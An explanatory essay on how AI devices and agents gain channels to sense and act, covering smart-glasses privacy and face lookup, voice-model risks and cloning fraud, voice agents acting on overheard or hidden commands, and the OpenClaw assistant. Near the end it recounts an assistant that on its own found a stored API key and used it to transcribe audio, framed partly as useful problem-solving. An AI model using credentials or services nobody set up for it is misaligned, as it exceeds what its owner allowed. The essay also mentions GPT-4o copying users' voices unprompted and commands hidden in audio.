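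*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists access among several properties that might together make an autonomous system dangerous, such as capability + autonomy + access. The plus signs mean only that the properties occur together, not that they can be scored and added. The properties are neither a universal checklist nor enough to produce a catastrophe. The paper also rejects a single formula that multiplies them for every case, because a system with no autonomy would then carry no risk. People can do severe harm with a system that takes no steps of its own, such as an oracle with a reckless owner. Cutting access makes some routes to harm harder but doesn't affect others.

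Bostrom and Chalmers both treat limiting a machine's channels as an early measure. In a press report excerpted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), Bostrom says that withholding the internet and robotic arms could be useful in the early stages of building a superintelligent machine, but he does not expect this to work for long. Chalmers thought a simulated world was almost certainly safer than a physical body for early systems. If they behaved well, their makers could allow limited communication, and later give them bodies and access to their own code. He also expected many of the benefits of advanced AI to come from such access, which gives makers a reason to expand it even if they have learned little from the previous stage.

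## Smart glasses and listening wearables

Smart glasses look like ordinary glasses but have microphones, small speakers and usually a camera in the frame, and many connect to an AI assistant. An assistant that only answers its wearer's questions is close to Bostrom's oracle, except that its sensors go wherever the wearer goes. Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, about 80% of the world market, according to CNA's *Dutch groups ask court to halt Meta smart glasses sales*. Other companies sell wristbands and clip-on recorders that listen to conversations. Many people within range of these devices are bystanders.

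### What a picture gives away

Suppose a woman wearing smart glasses asks their assistant how many calories are in her sandwich. The picture the glasses take also shows an envelope with her name and address, a shop sign across the street and the face of a man at the next table. A model that accepts images can read the envelope and use the sign to work out where she is. Face recognition software might identify the man. If she asks about her lunch every day, the pictures together show when she eats, where and with whom.

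When OpenAI added image input to GPT-4, it examined some of these risks and published the results in the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). In most cases, the model could narrow a photograph's location only to a city. OpenAI still warned that this could expose people who want to keep their location private, though it thought the model was unlikely to give an exact location on its own. However, anyone who has the city and a shop's name can look up the street. The finding also concerns a 2023 model, and current models may be more precise.

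According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 misused for facial recognition*, GPT-4 could also recognise prominent people, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because its training data included many pictures of them. It did not recognise people with few pictures online.

Dedicated face recognition software can identify a private person by comparing their face with those it has on file. It converts each face into a faceprint, a list of numbers that encodes the features and their spacing, and looks for a similar list. A single labelled photograph may be enough to make someone findable, though a lookalike can also produce a false match.

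In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected facial recognition software to a pair of Meta's smart glasses. PetaPixel's *These Meta Smart Glasses Reveal a Person's Private Details* (2024) describes how their system, I-XRAY, worked. The glasses streamed live video to Instagram, and a computer program scanned the stream for faces. The program ran each face through a search service, which 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* identifies as PimEyes, and looked the person up in public databases. A phone app then displayed the stranger's name, home address, phone number and parents' names.

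The glasses contributed only the video, so a manufacturer that leaves face recognition out of its product cannot stop a wearer from adding it if the product can send pictures elsewhere. Nguyen and Ardayfio did not release I-XRAY. According to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, they published a guide to removing oneself from the databases, but it helps only people who know they need it.

### Meta's unreleased face recognition

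Meta has not released face recognition for its glasses, but it has written at least part of the software. In June 2026, the magazine WIRED reported that the phone app for the glasses contained inactive code for a feature called NameTag. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that core components had been in the app since as early as January. NameTag would turn faces in the camera's view into faceprints and compare them with others stored on the wearer's phone. Biometric Update's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* relays WIRED's interpretation that the phone would first download those stored faceprints from Meta's servers.

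It is unclear whom the feature would recognise. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta glasses captured and shared intimate images without users' consent, lawsuit claims* (2026), Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has said it would help users remember the names of people they had met. But PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026) mentions reports that Meta employees said it could also recognise people with public Instagram accounts, which would include many strangers.

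Two families have sued Meta in Illinois, alleging that it made faceprints from Facebook and Instagram photographs without permission. Meta calls the suit meritless and says it has not decided whether to release anything and is not building a "universal face database". It has also reportedly removed the NameTag code from the app, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos* (2026).

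### What the devices capture, and when

The devices of 2026 differ mainly in what starts a recording and who receives it. The details of Apple's features below come from *AI wearables can listen and watch* (Shivam, 2026). Those of Amazon's wristband come from *AI devices that see, listen and record* by Eadicicco, who wore the wristband for CNN. The speaker that OpenAI is planning with the designer Jony Ive is known only from a report that Digital Trends passes on.

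| Device | What it captures | When | Where the data goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's camera glasses | Pictures, video, sound | When the wearer takes a photo or video, or asks the assistant about something in view | Meta may review data from AI requests |
| Amazon's Bee Pioneer wristband | Conversations | While the wearer has it recording | An app that offers reminders and advice |
| Apple's Live Rewind, on the Watch Series 12 | The previous 15 seconds of speech, as text | When the wearer presses the watch's crown twice | Processing stays on the device |
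| Apple's Siri Recap | Conversations, as summaries | When the wearer chooses, including at set times or places | Partly to Apple's cloud; Apple deletes unsaved data after seven days |
| OpenAI's speaker (reported only) | Sound, pictures and other sensor readings | Not known | OpenAI has not disclosed this |

Live Rewind plays a chime and shows a microphone symbol when the wearer activates it. Apple says the watch does not continuously transcribe conversations, but it must already be holding audio from before the button press to display what someone said then. The chime therefore sounds only after the watch has captured the other person's words.

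Bee kept a record of what people said and used it to make suggestions and inferences. During a board-game night, Eadicicco mentioned that she was moving to a new apartment in the autumn. The app later reminded her to book movers, which she found useful. It also told her that the move seemed to be causing anxiety about "stability", though she wasn't anxious, and suggested that she photograph a favourite corner of her old home. Amazon replied that such insights can be less precise early on and that users can mark them as wrong. Only the wearer sees the app, so a friend at the same table could not have corrected a mistaken inference about themselves.

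Meta plans to add Muse, an agent that can book appointments and find flights, to its glasses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta's new wearables bring an AI agent, cameras and fresh privacy concerns* (2026). The glasses now mostly sense and answer, but with Muse they could also act, possibly on an instruction someone had planted on a poster.

### The lawsuit over human reviewers

More than 70 people who bought, used or were recorded by Meta's glasses allege in a federal court case in Northern California that the company exposed intimate footage to contract workers in Kenya. Those workers review and label images to train Meta's AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that the plaintiffs describe footage of people undressing, having sex and entering passwords. One man says he left his glasses on a bathroom counter and later found pictures in his gallery of his family bathing. Another, Steven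 Beltran, says his pair switched on by mistake twice a day.

The complaint draws on a February 2026 investigation by two Swedish newspapers, which interviewed more than 30 people who had worked for Meta or its contractor Sama. Some reviewers said they could sometimes see faces that software should have blurred. Meta disputes the plaintiffs' allegations but accepts that it may review data from people who use its assistant. It says it filters the data to help remove identifying details. Much of the dispute is therefore about what buyers knew, how often the glasses recorded by accident and how well the filter works.

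No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In late August the plaintiffs added claims on behalf of bystanders (Berg, 2026, *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*). On 26 November CNA still described the American cases over private images as proposed class actions, meaning the plaintiffs were asking to sue on behalf of a larger group.

### The same fifteen seconds, handled three ways

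Marta is in a café, telling a friend that she starts cancer treatment on Monday and hasn't told her employer. Paul, a stranger at the next table, is wearing smart glasses. Some models have microphones that can pick up conversations the wearer isn't part of, according to the *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators.

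**If the audio stays on the device,** software on Paul's glasses or phone turns the fifteen seconds of speech into text and shows it to him, and no company has a copy. He might have overheard her anyway, but now he has her exact words and can save them or read them to someone else.

The audio goes to a company's server, where a model writes a summary saying that a woman is starting cancer treatment and her employer does not know. The company may delete the audio and keep the summary. A reviewer or anyone who broke into the server could read it, but they would have trouble telling whom it was about unless someone at the table had said Marta's name.

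The glasses' camera took a picture at the same moment. Face recognition matches it to Marta's name, and a search of her public profiles turns up her employer. Paul now has a medical secret about a named person and the name of the company she is keeping it from. If other wearers have recorded her, software could combine their records with his to work out her routine. The face match would not require an upload, since a system like NameTag could run it on Paul's phone.

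The assistant never contacts Marta or her employer. At most it displays text to Paul, and some harms can occur without that text. If Marta notices the glasses, she may stop talking, whether or not they are recording. The EDPB expects people to act less spontaneously when they think someone might be filming. The reviewers in the California case allegedly watched private footage that the assistant had never described to anyone. Women have also reported men using Meta's glasses to film them and posting the videos, which requires no AI output. Stein is still right that an agent without action tools has limited direct impact, but this leaves out what people can do with the information the agent collects.

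### What the safeguards cover

Meta's main protection for bystanders is a small white light on the frame. Shivam reports that the company made it larger and added a blinking pattern after Ireland's data protection regulator questioned whether people would get adequate notice. Rijo (2026) writes in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR* that many bystanders never notice such lights. Eadicicco found that lights on some wearables are hard to see because people seldom look at someone's wrist or shirt during a conversation.

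On newer models, the light stays off when the wearer asks the assistant about something in view, so someone who knows to look for it can still miss that the AI is using the camera. Biometric Update's *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera* points this out, citing Ray-Ban's published answers to customers. The man in the sandwich picture would have seen no light. Meta's reasoning is that pictures taken to answer such questions go to the AI and not to the wearer's gallery.

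Some owners have damaged or covered the light to record in secret. Meta's software now checks for this, and the company has disabled the cameras on thousands of pairs. Its head of wearables, Alex Himel, called the effort a "cat and mouse game" and said that owners had tampered with fewer than one in a thousand of the glasses sold, though Meta can count only the cases it knows about. Tamper detection makes the light more reliable when it is supposed to be on, but doesn't affect the AI requests for which Meta leaves the light off.

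Local processing, where the device analyses the data itself, keeps recordings away from the company and its contractors. According to the Cyprus Mail, Altman has said that most people would not want a device that watches and listens to their whole life to run on a cloud server, but that processing everything locally might take a couple of years longer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in September 2026 that new protections would stop anyone, including Meta, from accessing data from certain AI features on its glasses. Marta would benefit if Paul's glasses worked this way, but Paul would still have the transcript.

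Wearers can also choose whether to turn a feature on. Dhananjay Yadav, co-founder of the listening-pendant maker NeoSapien, argues that this choice covers only the wearer. "Their acceptance of an app's terms cannot reasonably represent everyone they later meet," he told Shivam. He would also ask for separate permission for each purpose, since someone may accept a transcript of a meeting but object to an analysis of their emotions. Opt-in also depends on the device recording only when the wearer asks it to. Varona (2026) reported in *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* that a user who sued Meta in October alleges that his glasses recorded conversations without the trigger words.

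All of these measures leave the decision to the wearer or the manufacturer. A passenger who sees a recording light on a crowded train may be unable to move away. Lauren Hendry Parsons of the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for online privacy, says in TechRadar's *The great privacy revolt* that "notification is not consent." She expects the burden to fall most heavily on people who already have little control, such as tenants, patients and workers. An employee, for example, may find it hard to ask a manager to take off smart glasses.

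European privacy law gives bystanders some protection, mostly against companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts a wearer who records for purely personal reasons, but not the company whose AI analyses the recording. The company cannot pass its duties on to the wearer. A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026) reports that the board expects companies to struggle to get valid consent from bystanders, and that it rejects consent given after the recording. Marta could object to a company's use of her words only if she found out that it had them. Yadav suggests that companies let bystanders ask for removal without becoming customers, and test their products with the people sitting opposite the wearer.

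### Venue bans and glasses without cameras

Venues can keep the devices out, which protects bystanders in a way that a light cannot. Courts in England, Wales and New York state have banned smart glasses. The pub chain Wetherspoon has restricted them, and British cinemas are introducing restrictions, partly because of film piracy. Oslo has banned camera glasses in its schools, and Norway's government plans a temporary ban in some public places, according to Kurier Wileński's *Nagrywające okulary pod lupą UE. Rosną obawy o prywatność* (2026). These rules work only if staff can tell smart glasses from ordinary ones, which manufacturers have made difficult.

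Some manufacturers are leaving out the camera. Meta announced a $349 pair without one in September 2026. Even Realities, a company in Shenzhen, has sold camera-free glasses since 2024, and its founder, Will Wang, thinks cameras should wait until companies have stronger safeguards. Without a camera, Paul's glasses could not photograph Marta for a face match, but if they had a microphone, they could still record and upload what she said. The Plaud One earbuds, from the AI recorder maker Plaud, record only when the wearer activates them. They alert people nearby with lights or an audio announcement, which people can hear without looking at the device.

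### The case for the devices

A camera makes smart glasses much more useful to a blind person. The glasses can describe a room aloud or warn of a hazard while leaving the wearer's hands free for a cane or a guide dog's harness. The EDPB lists audio assistance and real-time hazard warnings among the glasses' uses, and Parsons, despite her criticism, agrees that they could be useful to people with disabilities.

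Blind users and bystanders can want opposite things from the same feature. The service that The Decoder covered stopped describing people and blurred their faces, while still describing their surroundings. This protects bystanders' privacy, but a blind user may want to know who has just walked in, which a sighted person can see at a glance.

Other wearers benefit too. In Lisbon, Eadicicco asked Meta's glasses about a monastery and got an answer almost at once without taking out her phone. Glasses can also translate conversations, and TechRadar's interviewer pointed out that a woman could use them to film a potential attacker. Jitesh Ubrani, an analyst at the research firm IDC, recalls that people were similarly uneasy when cameras and microphones first became common on phones. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people usually have to hold up a phone to film someone.

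Few of these benefits require a company to keep the recording. A warning about a kerb is useful for only a few seconds, and Parsons argues that companies could show translations without storing the original speech. Using the footage to train AI is much harder to justify by these benefits, and the EDPB says bystanders would not reasonably expect it.

On 26 November 2026 a court in Amsterdam heard a case that Dutch consumer and digital rights groups had brought against Meta over its smart glasses. The groups want Meta to prevent secret filming, stop training AI on the recordings and halt sales in the Netherlands until it complies. Meta's lawyer replied that a manufacturer cannot be held responsible for every deliberate misuse, and denied that Meta trains AI on European recordings in breach of the law. The company also cited the glasses' value to people with impaired vision, according to ABC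 Color's *Justicia neerlandesa estudia prohibir gafas de Meta por permitir grabaciones clandestinas* (2026). The Dutch privacy regulator has advised people not to buy smart glasses, while the Dutch government opposes a general ban. The court has until 24 December to rule.

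## Voice models and automated phone calls

A voice assistant both receives and produces speech, often within the same second, so speech allows a comparison of a sensing channel and an output channel within one modality.

In May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles sound directly and can laugh and sing. ChatGPT could already hold a spoken conversation, but only through a pipeline of three models, in which the text model received a transcript. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the pipeline took an average of 2.8 seconds to answer with GPT-3.5 as the text model and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o averaged 0.32 seconds, about as fast as a person in conversation.

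OpenAI did not have the pipeline's intermediate text to filter, so it transcribed both sides of the conversation and ran its existing text filter over the transcript. That filter can catch threatening words, but it can't detect a threatening tone or identify whose voice is speaking, so those risks needed separate tests.

### Two risks of hearing and two of speaking

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for problems with the model. OpenAI turned some of their findings into measurements.

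| Side | Risk | OpenAI's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Identifying a person by voice | Trained the model to refuse | Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% |
| Hearing | Inferring traits from a voice | Trained the model to refuse or hedge | Correct responses rose from 60% to 84% |
| Speaking | Imitating a voice without permission | Preset voices and a separate program that checks the output | The program caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests |
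| Speaking | Persuading listeners | Measured the effect and rated the risk low | Conversations with the model shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person |

OpenAI divided speakers' traits into those that can be heard and those that can't. The model should refuse to guess a trait that can't be heard, such as intelligence. It may answer cautiously about an audible trait such as accent, for example by saying that the person sounds British. The 84% accuracy figure covers both groups, so roughly one response in six was still wrong. The rule about identifying people has an exception for famous quotations. If a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", the model should name Abraham Lincoln, because the identification comes from the words rather than the voice.

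Both of these measures limit what the model says. The model still receives all the information in a user's voice, and refusing to answer questions about that information would not stop it from giving worse answers to people with certain accents. OpenAI tested for this separately with 27 recorded voices from many countries and found that the model performed slightly, but not significantly, worse than with OpenAI's own preset voices.

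The imitation risk came partly from the model itself, since in rare cases during testing GPT-4o replied in the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained it to use voices made with actors and added a classifier that compares the output with the approved voice while the model is speaking and cuts it off if they differ. About 4% of the classifier's alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false, so it sometimes ended conversations that were fine. Because the classifier is separate from the model, it can work even when the model's training fails. OpenAI lists no similar safeguard to stop the model from identifying speakers, so preventing that depends on the model refusing.

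The persuasion study involved more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. They listened to an audio clip from GPT-4o or a human, or had a conversation with one of them, and reported which party they would hypothetically prefer. The model's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips. A week later, the effects of its clips and conversations had mostly faded. OpenAI rated the model's written persuasion slightly higher than its spoken persuasion, at the bottom of the medium level. But these results are for a 2024 model, and Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that newer models beat champion debaters in text. Some of OpenAI's testers also worried that false claims would be more convincing in an emotional voice.

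The card also reports that background noise, echoes and interruptions seemed to make the model's safety training less reliable. OpenAI's evidence was only anecdotal, but it suggests that a poor microphone could affect what a model will say as well as what it understands.

### The voice models of 2026

GPT-4o's voice mode still took turns. Uberti and Malkani, two OpenAI engineers, explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* that earlier systems relied on a small model to guess when the user had finished. Guessing too early cut the user off, and guessing too late made the reply feel slow. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, does not use such a model. It listens while it speaks and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or call a tool, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). It sends harder questions to a larger model in the background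 while the conversation continues.

Agora, a company that sells connections for voice systems, tested 60 sounds that should not have interrupted the assistant. The older voice mode stopped for 22 of them, and GPT-Live stopped for one. But GPT-Live is always deciding whether to speak, which gives it more chances to decide wrongly, and Agora also found that it might join conversations not addressed to it.

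OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) focuses on what the model says to its user. OpenAI tested it on recordings from real users that older models had handled badly, so the results don't describe ordinary use. The share of safe responses to requests about illegal behaviour rose from 74% with the older mode to 97%. For emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the assistant for company or comfort, the share fell from 88% to 82%, but this change was not statistically significant.

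The card has much less on the four risks from 2024. Testers tried impersonation and speaker identification, and OpenAI reports that the model followed its policy on voice cloning without extra training, but it gives no figures for either. Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's framework for severe risks in 2024. The new card lists three and omits persuasion, though testers did look at scams and manipulation. GPT-Live cannot run code and has few tools of its own. OpenAI cites this as a reason that the model's cybersecurity risk is low, and promises to reassess before adding more tools. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since added a card for an update, GPT-Live-1.1.

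OpenAI and Google now treat voice imitation differently. GPT-Live uses nine preset voices in ChatGPT, with safeguards against copying a real person's voice. Google offers more than 2,000 preset voices, according to *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, and also lets some paying developers copy a particular voice after a check that the speaker has consented aloud. Google thus offers as a product feature what OpenAI treated as a risk in 2024, when it built a classifier to suppress voice imitation. The feature has ordinary uses, such as letting a company keep a recognisable brand voice.

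Both companies mark their audio with SynthID, a watermark that people cannot hear but software can detect. The watermark could help an investigator who has a recording, but it does little for someone who has just answered a call, and not all voice tools add it. Google also names several services that connect its voice models to existing phone lines, so a conversational model can reach anyone with a telephone number.

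### The call that imitated President Biden

The best-known misuse of a cloned voice on the telephone used a recorded message and involved no conversation. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The message urged Democrats to stay home and save their vote for the November election, although people can vote in both.

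Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the message. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, said that Kramer paid him $150 to make the recording with commercially available voice software. The software had no connection to a telephone, so Kramer supplied the output channel himself by arranging for others to place the calls. Limits on what an AI system can reach would therefore not have stopped him, though limits on whose voice the software would copy might have.

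The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Voters who called back reached her, and the state attorney general announced an investigation the day after the calls. The false number made the message more credible, but it also helped expose the deception quickly.

On 8 February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which generally requires callers to get the recipient's consent before using an artificial or prerecorded voice. Kramer's message was a recording, so the law arguably covered it already. The ruling matters more for systems like GPT-Live and Gemini 4 Live, which generate each sentence during the call instead of playing a recording. A company can't avoid the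 consent rule by arguing that its AI agent talks like a live person.

The penalties that followed concerned the phone number more than the voice. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million for failing to verify caller ID information properly. New Hampshire separately charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. His lawyer had argued that the national party did not recognise the primary, that Biden was not a declared candidate in it, and that the message never gave Biden's name. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The charges were under state election law, and the acquittal left the FCC's ruling and fine in place.

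### Fraud, and whether listeners can tell

Criminals use the same technique to get money, typically by posing as a relative in trouble or a senior colleague. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of harms from speech generators, notes that voice-related reports in an international database of AI incidents rose sharply from March 2023. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were impersonating senior US officials in AI-generated voice messages.

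The scale of voice-cloning scams is hard to judge from official statistics. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in March 2025 that consumers lost $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024. That figure includes scams by text message, email and callers using their own voices, and it doesn't show how much was lost to cloned voices. Many victims never report the loss, and victims often can't say whether a voice was cloned, since a person who believed it may never learn how the caller produced it.

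Controlled studies show that people often mistake synthetic voices for real ones. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (Mai et al., 2023), 529 people listened to real and synthetic clips and recognised the synthetic ones 73% of the time. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested newer cloning software. Participants identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they heard a real voice and its clone, they judged that both belonged to the same person about 80% of the time.

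The participants in these experiments knew that some of the voices were fake, and they had no reason to panic. Someone whose daughter seems to be calling from a police station has neither advantage, and a phone line removes some of the detail that might give a clone away. But people know their relatives' voices far better than a stranger's, and they can hang up and call back on a number they trust, which works however good the clone is.

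One such call can harm several people. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a classification of synthetic voice risks, distinguishes people directly affected by a fake voice from people whose voices were used to make it without their consent. If a criminal copies a daughter's voice from a video and uses it to call her parents, she has been wronged even if they don't believe the call, and she may never find out.

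### Hearing correctly and acting wrongly

A voice agent can also do harm when nobody intends to deceive, because much of the speech its microphone picks up is not meant for it. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) argues that audio systems have become much better at recognising words than at deciding whether to act on them.

A voice agent can make at least six kinds of mistake. It may order milk because a character on television said to, or unlock a door for a guest who has no right to open it. It may mishear a number, or act on "fifty" before the speaker corrects it to "fifteen". When two of its tools disagree, it may choose between them arbitrarily. It may also obey a command that an attacker has hidden in a sound, which is a form of prompt injection.

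In an example of the third mistake, a man asks his assistant to send a parcel to number fifteen, but as he says the number, someone nearby says "fifty". The order costs money and is hard to reverse.

The agent should send the parcel only if the man was talking to it, if he is allowed to place orders, and if it has the words right. Latif and colleagues give these conditions illustrative probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.55. If the three are independent, the chance that the order is what an authorised user wanted is

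p = 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.55 ≈ 0.42

The agent can act or ask. Let *G* be the value of a correct action, *C* the cost of a wrong one and *κ* the bother of a question. Acting is worth pG − (1 − p)C on average. Asking is worth G − κ, provided that the answer settles the matter. Acting is therefore the better choice only when

p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C)

With G = 1, κ = 0.3 and a penalty of 10 for a wrong parcel, the agent needs to be at least 97% sure to send the parcel without asking. Sending it at once would be worth about −5.4 on average, while asking "fifteen or fifty?" would be worth 0.7. If the man had only asked for the weather, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 85% would be enough.

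Even if better hearing made the agent certain of the number, *p* would rise only to about 0.77, because the agent would still be unsure who was speaking and to whom. In the paper's example, the man answers "fifteen" and the agent places the order, but this follows from the formula only if his answer also removes those other doubts. If the bystander had answered "fifty" instead, asking the question would have made the agent more confident in the wrong address.

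Latif and colleagues tested a separate decision step between a model and its tools. The step can let an action through, wait, ask a question or stay silent. They used recordings from smart glasses that included real requests and side talk, meaning speech not addressed to the assistant. The decision step reduced the share of side talk the model acted on from 41% to 8%, and the share of genuine requests it fulfilled from 88% to 85%. The latter figure is 85% if every question gets a useful answer, and 79% if one in five does not.

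The decision step worked much less well when the model judged from a written transcript whether someone was addressing it. It acted on 22% of the side talk, because people often use the same words with each other as with an assistant. A text-only pipeline discards the evidence an agent needs to ignore a bystander. Direct audio is therefore riskier for privacy, but it can make a system's actions safer if the system uses that evidence.

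Waiting for corrections also helped, though only in simulation. An agent that acted immediately acted on the wrong words in 39% of the high-risk requests in which the speaker made a correction. An agent that waited for the end of a risky request did so in 2%, and waiting added an average delay of less than half a second across all requests. The recorded tests used three openly available models of modest size and no commercial product, so the error rates of GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live could be quite different.

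A simpler remedy is to confirm every risky action. Latif and colleagues accept that this works well when actions divide clearly into risky and safe, and it was the best policy in their main simulation. How the user confirms matters too. In Google's programming tool Antigravity, a developer can approve routine steps by voice, but high-impact actions require a click, so speech from a television can't approve them. This rule is harder to apply on an ordinary phone call, where the agent may have only the caller's voice.

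A model can also be trained to ignore commands from the wrong speaker. Latif and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a model ignored 91% of these commands, compared with 66% for their own decision step on a similar test. They argue that the trained model still doesn't consider how serious an action's consequences would be. The two approaches can be combined, with the trained model identifying the speaker and the decision step determining whether that identification is good enough to act on.

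Either way, the assistant has to analyse a bystander's voice before it can ignore it. This is close to the speaker identification that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse, although checking whether a voice belongs to the registered user is less intrusive than working out a stranger's name. Latif and colleagues recommend analysing voices on the device, registering them only with consent, and discarding speech not meant for the agent.

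## OpenClaw, an assistant that gained channels week by week

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI assistant that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started it in November 2025. Unlike GPT-Live, which has few tools, OpenClaw had a command line from the start. Steinberger, volunteers and coding agents then connected it to one channel after another, and the project's public release notes give dates for many of these additions.

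### A log of the channels

Steinberger's first experiment, in April 2025, could only read. He loaded his WhatsApp messages into a language model and asked it questions such as what made a friendship meaningful, as he recounts in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*. He expected the large AI companies to build a proper assistant, but he was still waiting in November, so he connected WhatsApp to Claude Code in about an hour. A short program passed each message to Claude Code and sent back the answer. The link carried only text, but Claude Code could already run commands on his computer, including many small programs he had written for other purposes. He spent a few more hours adding image input because he wanted to send a picture of an event poster and ask whether he was free that day.

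| Date | Channel | Who added it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | WhatsApp messages, in and out | Steinberger |
| November 2025 | Images in | Steinberger |
| By 13 December 2025 | Wake-word listening, cameras, a display, a phone app, a synthetic voice | Steinberger, with coding agents |
| 14 December 2025 | Control of a web browser | Steinberger's project |
| 27 December 2025 | Discord, a group chat service | An outside contributor known as Shadow |
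| January 2026 | Location of the user's devices | The project's developers |
| April 2026 | Answers from the full agent during live phone calls | The project's developers |

The record for 13 December comes from a WhatsApp group to which Steinberger had added the developer Felix Krause and the bot. In a message in German, the bot thanked Steinberger for building it a body, with "eyes, ears, a face", and listed the five additions. The list is more useful than the thanks, which are weak evidence about the system because Steinberger had given the bot a playful personality. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2025) confirms the wake word, the display and the phone app in a release dated the next day. It doesn't mention the cameras or the synthetic voice, though OpenClaw's later introduction for new users includes cameras and voice.

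The bot's message also thanked Steinberger for running four simultaneous sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to upgrade it. He says Codex wrote most of the software. He also gave the assistant access to its own source code and documentation, so users can ask it to modify itself when a feature is missing.

Steinberger added Discord support so that he could show people the bot without giving his phone number to strangers. Shadow had sent him the code, and he hesitated at first because the project was supposed to be a WhatsApp relay. The project was then called Clawdis, and the release that included Discord (Clawdis, 2025) let owners list approved users and make the bot wait until someone mentioned it.

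An early addition was a timer called the "heartbeat", which from 27 November ran the agent every ten minutes by default, even when nobody had sent a new message. This let the agent use its existing channels while its owner was asleep, though it added no new ones.

### The voice message in Marrakesh

Soon after adding image support, Steinberger went to Marrakesh. The internet connection was poor but WhatsApp worked, so he used the assistant to translate and to find places. Once, in a hurry, he sent a voice message asking about a restaurant. He had built support only for text and images, so he was surprised when the typing indicator appeared and the assistant answered.

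He asked the assistant how it had done this. As he retells its explanation, it took five steps:

1. It received a file with no ending to show what kind it was, inspected the contents and identified it as audio.
2. It converted the recording to another format with a program on the computer.
3. It looked for speech recognition software but found that none was installed.
4. It found a stored key to OpenAI's services and sent the recording there for transcription.
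5. It read the transcript and answered the question.

The evidence for this episode is Steinberger's account, which relies on the assistant's description of its own actions. A log of the commands would be better evidence, since language models can describe their own work inaccurately. The changelog lists optional audio transcription on 26 November, two days after the project's first public description. Steinberger doesn't date the trip, so the option may already have existed when he took it. If he had set it up, though, the assistant would not have needed to improvise.

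Each step was routine for a programming agent, but the result was surprising because the assistant's feature list included only text and images. The assistant also had a command line, network access and an API key for a speech-to-text service. Those three things are enough to transcribe a recording, so the assistant could already do this before Steinberger sent one.

In February 2026, the software developer Simon Willison asked his own copy of OpenClaw to list its tools, which included file editing, a command line, web search and a browser (Willison, 2026, *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*). An agent's reach is everything its tools can do together, so these tools add to it even though none is a microphone or a loudspeaker.

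| Tools held | Channel they imply |
|---|---|
| Command line, network access, key to a transcription service | Hearing recorded speech |
| Command line, network access, key to a speech synthesiser | Speaking in recorded messages |
| Browser, the user's logged-in accounts | Publishing or buying in the user's name |
| Calendar, link to a home-automation hub | Heating a room before someone gets up |
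| Command line, file editing, its own source code | Any channel for which the agent can write working code |

Krause uses the fourth combination. His assistant checks the calendar at five in the morning, and if his fiancée has a day shift at the hospital, it turns on an electric heater to warm the bathroom.

The table also helps in working out how to remove a channel. If Steinberger had deleted the OpenAI key, the assistant could still have downloaded free speech recognition software, a slower route that he mentions. Blocking network access for its commands would have closed both routes but also stopped much of what he wanted the assistant to do. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, hearing was a reachable capability. United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine* quotes an early user who describes the reach of such an assistant as "everything a person could do with that Mac mini".

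### Problem-solving or unrequested use of a key

Steinberger describes this as the moment he realized what the assistant could do. He had asked a question and wanted an answer, the key was his, and the cost was probably trivial. A human assistant would also be expected to find a way to open an unfamiliar file, and an assistant that stopped at every unfamiliar format would be much less useful.

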